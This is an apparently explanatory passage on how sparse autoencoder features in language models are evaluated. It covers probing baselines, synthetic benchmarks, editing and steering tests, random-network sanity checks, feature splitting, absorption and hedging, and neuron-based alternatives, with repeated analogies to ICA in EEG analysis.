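Nobody has a complete list of variables for models trained on ordinary text, but researchers can label some of them. In a sparse probing test, they select the few features that differ most between texts with and without a concept, then train a classifier on only those features. SAEBench does this for 35 questions, such as what language a text is in or what profession a person has. Classifiers trained on SAE features clearly beat one trained on the same number of raw activation channels, which scored 0.65.

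Raw channels are an easy baseline, because there is little reason to expect a concept to line up with one channel. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used a harder baseline, comparing SAE probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression on the whole activation, on 113 yes-or-no datasets they collected. To avoid picking winners after the fact, they used validation data to choose the best method for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, then compared the two choices on separate test data.

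With plenty of data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average benefit when examples were scarce or when one answer was much rarer than the other. For randomly flipped labels, the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found no advantage for the SAE probe.

A weak baseline would have led to a different conclusion. SAE probes that used only the last token beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Using each feature's highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% in a fairer comparison where the ordinary probes could also use the whole text.

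A labelled probe can beat an SAE even if the SAE's features are real, because the probe is trained to detect one concept while the SAE has to describe everything. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that even a perfect set of features might offer only a mild advantage. More seriously for interpretation, they found that the wrong feature can score highly. One feature distinguished human from AI-written text with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.82, where guessing would give 0.5. It responded mainly to punctuation, and in this dataset the AI texts more often ended with a full stop.

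The labels can also be wrong. One feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences but often didn't match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. Three large language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and rejected a quarter of their labels. On the sentences with rejected labels, the feature did considerably better than logistic regression trained on the original labels. Checking the feature only against the original labels would have counted its correct answers on these sentences as mistakes.

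### Artificial activations with known features

The complete set of true features is known only in artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations of 768 numbers each from 16,384 known features, about 34 of which are active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever", for example, can be active only when "dog" is. The benchmark tests whether SAEs with 4,096 features can recover the known features' directions from the activations alone.

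Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an average F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for labelled probes. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first part of the dictionary alone as well as from the whole. When more features were allowed to be active, all the SAEs missed fewer true features but produced more false positives.

The activations in these data are sums of fixed directions by construction. Real activations may not be, and people sometimes blame this for the failures of SAEs, but it can't explain the errors here. The SAEs had fewer features than the data did, which makes them more likely to combine several true features into one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this shortage of features realistic, because they expect language models to have more features than any SAE.

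How accurately an SAE reconstructed the activations was a poor guide to how well it recovered the true features. One type, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved further and its recovery of the features got worse. It was evidently exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. Similar problems could affect SAEs trained on real models, but the benchmark can't show how often, since nobody knows how many features a real model has or how they are related.

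### Changing the text and changing the feature

So far, most of these tests only compare a feature with a variable. Researchers can also change the text so that a known variable changes, and see whether the feature changes with it. To test whether the feature affects the model's output, they can change the feature itself.

Deliberate blinks and muscle paralysis test EEG components by changing a source and observing the effect on the components. Changing the text tests a language-model feature in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with a feature that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly (AUC 0.99). When they translated the test texts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then tried the phrase in 15 other languages. The feature was most active in English and did not activate at all in French, so it detects the English words more than the idea of a living room,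 which English examples alone could not have shown.

EEG has hardly any counterpart to changing a feature. Deleting a component alters the recording, but the brain has already done whatever it was going to do. In a language model, the later layers compute their output from the altered activation. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set a feature f to a chosen strength α, rebuild the activation, and add back the part of the original that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Because rebuilding is linear, this amounts to

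x(new) = x + (α − h_f) d_f

where h_f is the feature's original strength and d_f its direction. Setting α to zero gives x − h_f d_f, which is the same operation as subtracting an ICA component and carries the same risk of overcorrection.

RAVEL, a test in SAEBench, checks both the intended effect and the side effects of changing features. The experimenter copies some feature strengths from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". The model's answers should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. It therefore combines sensitivity and specificity, as in the experiments that varied muscle tension and brain state separately. A method that uses labels to find the best directions scored 0.87.

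*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports an average score of 0.71 over five runs for one public SAE. The edits scored 0.68 for making the intended change, which implies about 0.74 for leaving other facts alone. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 overall, because all the other facts would stay the same. The SAE's features therefore allow some selective control, though less than a score of 0.71 might suggest.

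### Steering the model's output

To steer a model, researchers strengthen a feature while the model writes and see whether the concept appears in the text. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this with 500 concepts at each of four places in two versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. They took the concepts from existing descriptions of SAE features. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

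score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the whole score zero, so a model that just repeats "baseball" gets no credit for mentioning baseball.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning (further training). Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a direction computed by subtracting the average activation of texts without the concept from that of texts with it. They also did worse at detecting concepts, in a test that included texts where a related word had a different meaning. For example, a detector for river banks would have to ignore a savings bank.

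The poor steering results could mean that the features have little effect, or that their descriptions are wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen tested the second possibility by describing features differently. They ran posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, through Gemma 2 and looked for features whose activity predicted the tags users had given the posts. Steering with these features came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning, but still did worse than prompting.

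This is good evidence that wrong descriptions explain part of the earlier failure, but it is less informative about typical features. Jørgensen and Hansen removed features with a low score for influence on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches among the rest. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues, by their account, had used one value for all. AxBench tests whether an SAE can supply a given concept, while the newer study shows that some features can steer well if the experimenter can choose the concepts.

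Successful steering also does not show what the feature does in normal use. The experimenters held each feature at a fixed strength between 100 and 575 on every token, including those where it would normally be inactive. If the model then writes about baseball, the feature is sufficient to produce text about baseball, but the model may rely on other features when it writes about baseball without steering. To find out, researchers have to remove the feature and see what the model can no longer do.

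### Removing features without damaging others

SAEBench includes two tests that remove features. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to judge people's professions partly by their gender. Removing the features most closely linked to gender should make it better at recognizing professions. Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. Removing the features for one profession should make its classifier less accurate and leave the others unaffected. Both tests measure the effect on added classifiers, not on what the language model writes.

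Chanin checked the tests on artificial data from SynthSAEBench, where the true directions are known and an SAE's quality can be measured by how closely its directions match them. The table gives the rank correlation between test score and quality. A good test should have a high correlation for features that the SAEs are large enough to learn, and a correlation near zero for features too rare for them to learn, which serve as a negative control.

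| Test | Learnable features | Rare features (negative control) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Targeted perturbation, 10 features removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| Targeted perturbation, 100 removed | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 removed | 0.65 | not tested |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 removed | −0.64 | not tested |

Targeted perturbation fails the negative control. Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable when it removes ten features, but when Chanin tested it on a perfect dictionary made of the true features, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than that dictionary. On a real language model, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 features, as if training made the SAE worse.

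Sparse probing did better, but its accuracy saturates. Probes using 16 SAE features detected the learnable features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, although the average match between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier can evidently combine several imperfect features into a good detector, so an accurate probe doesn't show that any single feature matches the concept.

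SAEBench had concluded, partly from the two removal tests, that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best. That conclusion still has support, because they also did best on RAVEL and recovered the most accurate features from the artificial data. Claims that a feature can be deleted safely have less support. SAEBench includes a more direct test, in which researchers suppress features linked to hazardous biology and check that the model still answers other questions. But the smaller Gemma 2 model had enough knowledge for only one of the available tests of this kind. Kantamneni and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which suppressing features removed such knowledge less effectively than existing methods did.

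## Controls, splitting and merging in language-model features

Chanin showed with artificial data that a dictionary can score well on a removal test without containing the true features. Other researchers looked for the same weakness in real language models by training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on untrained networks or fixing parts of an SAE at random values. Several common scores fell surprisingly little.

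Sparse autoencoders also split and merge known variables, partly for the same reasons as ICA. But mistaken splits are harder to identify, because no law of physics determines what a true feature looks like.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions whose parameters were random. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. Another control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, so the input no longer even identified the words.

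A language model wrote a description of each feature from the examples that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to judge whether the feature was active on marked tokens in a set of texts. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the control with random words were close to chance.

Random networks can earn such scores because they scramble a token's numbers without erasing which token it is. If an activation is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

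Wx = (WD)z

which is a sum of the same few ingredients along new directions. An SAE can still find them. In an untrained network, one feature was active on "trainers" and another on "papers". These features follow the text correctly, but they reflect nothing the network has learned.

The random-word control is closer to the swim-cap recordings of people walking, because it blocks the signal completely. The description score passed that control, so it can distinguish structured text from noise, but it can't show that a feature comes from learning.

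The overlap is not universal. Random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and an earlier study of one-layer networks found a clear gap between trained and random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that Karvonen and colleagues' SAEs recovered much more structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. A model has to work out the board position from the whole list of moves, so a random network can't just pass it on from the input. This suggests testing features on variables that the model has to compute.

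Heap and colleagues did find one measure that separated the networks. They calculated how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is token i's share of the activity. A feature that is active only on "trainers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. A high value alone is no sign of quality, because the control with random words also had one. But only the trained networks had features that combined high entropy with accurate descriptions.

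### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized the SAE instead. Their main tests used a middle layer of Gemma 2 and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds:

- **Random directions:** each feature's direction is random and fixed, and the SAE learns only when to activate it.
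- **Nearly random directions:** each direction can move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Random detectors:** the weights that determine when a feature is active are random and fixed, and the SAE learns only the thresholds and directions.

The table gives results for one type of SAE with 160 features active at a time. Probing means recognizing a concept from the best one or five features. Editing is the RAVEL test, which changes one fact and checks that others stay the same.

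| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Nearly random directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random detectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Many of the gaps between the restricted and trained SAEs are small, but Korznikov and colleagues go too far in concluding that the two match. They report 0.69 for the restricted SAEs against 0.72 for the trained ones on probing, 0.73 against 0.72 on editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on the accuracy of automatic descriptions. These figures use the best of the three restricted SAEs for each test, and none of the three did well on every test. Across two language models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for one-feature probing and 20 of 30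 for editing.

The SAE that did best at editing is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to something it has learned. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2,304 ≈ 0.02. Training can therefore make each feature about 30 times more similar to a useful concept than chance would. The SAE with fixed random directions scored only 0.55, slightly above the roughly 0.5 that an edit with no effect would score. In a later layer, even the fully trained SAE scored just 0.51, so the close agreement there means little.

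The probing result is more damaging, because an SAE with fixed random directions scored within 0.03 of the trained one. The team had drawn these directions to match the covariance of real activations, so they carried some information about the model. Even when the team drew them uniformly, without that information, the gap was only about 0.05. The experimenters pick the best of tens of thousands of features for each concept, so some will fit by chance. A high probing score therefore can't validate the trained features. Sphering presented the same problem for the dipole test in EEG, since most of its components passed.

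One objection is that features may be meaningful only in groups. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and steer single features, and that groups don't help much. In the table, the trained SAE's lead over the best restricted SAE grows from 0.03 with one feature to 0.05 with five. They present their results as a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs", and recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE report how much it outperforms the random versions.

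Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many spots in the salmon's brain without correcting for their number, so some seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should treat an explanation of an AI network as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives.

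### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when an SAE spreads one variable over several narrower features, for example when it has one feature for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues studied splitting using the first letter of a word, which anyone can check. No SAE they tested detected first letters as well as a probe trained on labelled examples.

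*Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an SAE for hierarchical concepts, describes a test for splitting. The experimenter finds the best feature for a letter, adds further features, and counts the letter as split if F1 rises by more than 0.03. Suppose the capital-L feature catches 60 of 100 words that start with L and has no false detections. Its F1 is 120/160 = 0.75. If a second feature catches the other 40, F1 rises to 1, so the letter counts as split.

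Chanin and colleagues also found a less obvious failure, which they call absorption. A feature that seems to mean "starts with L" is inactive on some words that start with L, because a more specific feature carries that information instead.

The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the activation for "lion" is the sum of two directions at right angles, one for the initial L and one for the animal, each with a strength of 1. Two separate features rebuild it with a total strength of 2, while a single "lion" feature pointing halfway between the two directions rebuilds it equally well with a strength of √2 ≈ 1.41. The penalty is therefore lower if the "lion" feature absorbs the letter and the "starts with L" feature stays inactive. Adjusting the SAE's settings reduced absorption but did not eliminate it.

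Splitting resembles ICA returning two blink components after an electrode cap slips. Two blink components are an error because a blink has one source in the head, whereas capital and small letters are both real categories. Absorption is more clearly an error, because spelling determines which words start with L. Deleting the "starts with L" feature would leave the letter in place for "lion", much as deleting one of two blink components leaves half of the blinks. But ICA has no penalty for using several components at once, so its objective does not favour exceptions like "lion".

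### Hedging

An SAE with too few features tends to merge concepts. In *Feature Hedging* (2025), Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso attribute this to the reconstruction error, which is lower when the SAE reconstructs several concepts roughly than when it reconstructs one perfectly.

Consider an SAE with room for a single feature. Half of the texts contain only the concept "dog", and the other half contain both "dog" and "golden retriever". Each concept has a strength of 1, and their directions are at right angles. If the feature points exactly along "dog", the squared error is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, or 0.5 on average. If it leans towards "golden retriever" by an angle θ, the average error is

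½ sin²θ + ½ [2 − (cos θ + sin θ)²]

The error is smallest, at 0.19, when tan 2θ = 2, or θ ≈ 32°. The best reconstruction therefore comes from a "dog" feature with a good deal of "golden retriever" mixed in. The SAEs in the study also had a single minimum between the broader concept and the sum of the two.

When two concepts tend to exclude each other, the feature a sparse autoencoder learns for one contains a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty did not prevent this, but an autoencoder with enough features recovered the true features despite the correlation.

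Hedging resembles the merging in ICA when there are more sources than channels. The negative mixture also has a counterpart in ICA, the blink component that contains an inverted alpha wave. A larger dictionary helped with hedging in these artificial examples, whereas extra electrodes don't help ICA separate sources that are active together. But a larger dictionary can also increase splitting and absorption.

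### Whether any dictionary size is right

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find a complete and unique list of indivisible features. They combined SAEs of different sizes and showed that the lists of features were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. Many features of a large SAE were combinations of features from a smaller one, as if "Paris" were the sum of "France" and "capital city".

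The second SAE can make the same errors as any other, so the parts it finds may not be the true ones. Still, the result is evidence against treating the entries of one dictionary as a model's basic units. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, or looking for the basic units with another method.

EEG analysts also get different components when they change the number that ICA extracts. For instance, a frontal theta component may disappear after they discard 1% of the variance. But the number of eyes and muscles in the head doesn't depend on the settings, so one set of components can be closer to the truth than another. With language models, there may be no correct answer to whether "Paris" is one feature or two.

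### What could replace the dipole fit

The dipole fit is a useful test because ICA receives no information about head shape. A comparable test for a dictionary feature would need a property that true features should have and that SAE training does not directly reward. Reconstruction accuracy does not qualify because SAEs are trained to achieve it. Agreement with known variables does, but it can be checked only for concepts that researchers thought to label.

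Stability is another possible test. If two SAEs with different random starting points find the same feature, the match is unlikely to be due to chance. Many features would fail this test, since Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which features changed with the starting point or the settings. Passing would not be enough to show that a feature is real, because most of the false brain components in the walking recordings reappeared in both halves of the data.

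Researchers can also check whether a feature helps with a task whose answer they already know, which is a demanding test. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used a model's individual neurons to search for behaviours that finetuning had hidden in it. But a tool can find a hidden behaviour without dividing the model into its true parts, just as regression can remove a blink from EEG without identifying its source.

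A third proposal is to check whether the geometry of the activations matches the geometry of the world. *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a video of a walking wolf, where a group of directions in a vision model changed in step with the animal's movement. SAEs aren't trained to produce such a match, so finding one is good evidence. The test is hard to apply to concepts without a shape, such as irony. The example also suggests that some features need several directions, much as the heart's field needs three scalp maps, and an ordinary SAE would have to split these features.

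### The network's own neurons

Neurons offer a comparison that requires no dictionary. In each layer of a language model, a block called the MLP computes a long list of numbers, called neurons, and applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. The network's design therefore singles out the neurons, whereas an SAE's directions depend on its training objective.

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. Preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative values separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable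 by its most generous measure.

Much of the difference depends on what counts as a single function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", and regards the later detections as offshoots of one concept. That is plausible, but a loose enough rule for offshoots could make almost any neuron appear to have a single function. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how loose the rule is and on how many weak activations are included. Like the expert labels in EEG, the percentages depend on a judgment of coherence.

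In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron is active for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

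This measure depends less on how generously one groups the inputs, but it relies on a tool called the J-lens to translate a neuron's output into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy data can corrupt the J-lens, and propose an improved version. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, although most represented related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons even if each one is easy to interpret.

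Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested whether descriptions of neurons predict their behaviour. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, and single-word features in an untrained network might pass this test too. A harder test used new text written from the description. Some of this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

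The same study set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. The model sends each token to a few of many specialized blocks, but the 92.2% figure excludes another block that processes every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), reports that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that block is included. The reply also tested 23 models with the same limit on the error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so a full account of even one prediction could be very long.

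Results also differ between kinds of network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components described AlexNet, an early image network, better than neurons did. Cammarata attributes the untidy neurons in another early image network to its architecture, so newer models may not share the problem.

Dictionaries would still be needed even if concepts overlapped little in the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little overlap there but considerable overlap in the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on that stream, where the network's design doesn't single out a set of directions comparable to the neurons. For tracing how a model reaches an output, however,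 neurons are a serious alternative to SAE features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons gave an equally sparse description.

### Immature methods or no single answer

Sparse autoencoders' failures may occur because the methods are still poor at finding features that exist, or because a model has no single correct list of features to find.

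Artificial data show that poor methods are at least part of the problem. Korznikov and colleagues packed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions and gave each SAE the right number of features. When all features were equally common, one type of SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so training could find the correct answer. Another type recovered only three features yet still explained about two thirds of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the best SAE recovered 43% and the other three types 7 to 9%, mostly the most common ones. The method that did best here had no such advantage on a real language model.

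These data can't be used to test the second explanation, because the researchers built them from a fixed list of features. Leask and colleagues' results fit that explanation better, as does Cammarata's observation that a small image network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. If the level of detail varies between networks that do the same task, there may be no correct level for a dictionary either.

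If SAEs disagree because the methods are immature, better SAEs should increasingly agree across starting points and dictionary sizes. If they disagree because there is no single answer, better SAEs should continue to disagree while performing equally well on tests that random dictionaries fail. Each explanation could be right for different features. Failing to detect the L in "lion" is an error, but dividing dogs into breeds may only be a finer scale of description.
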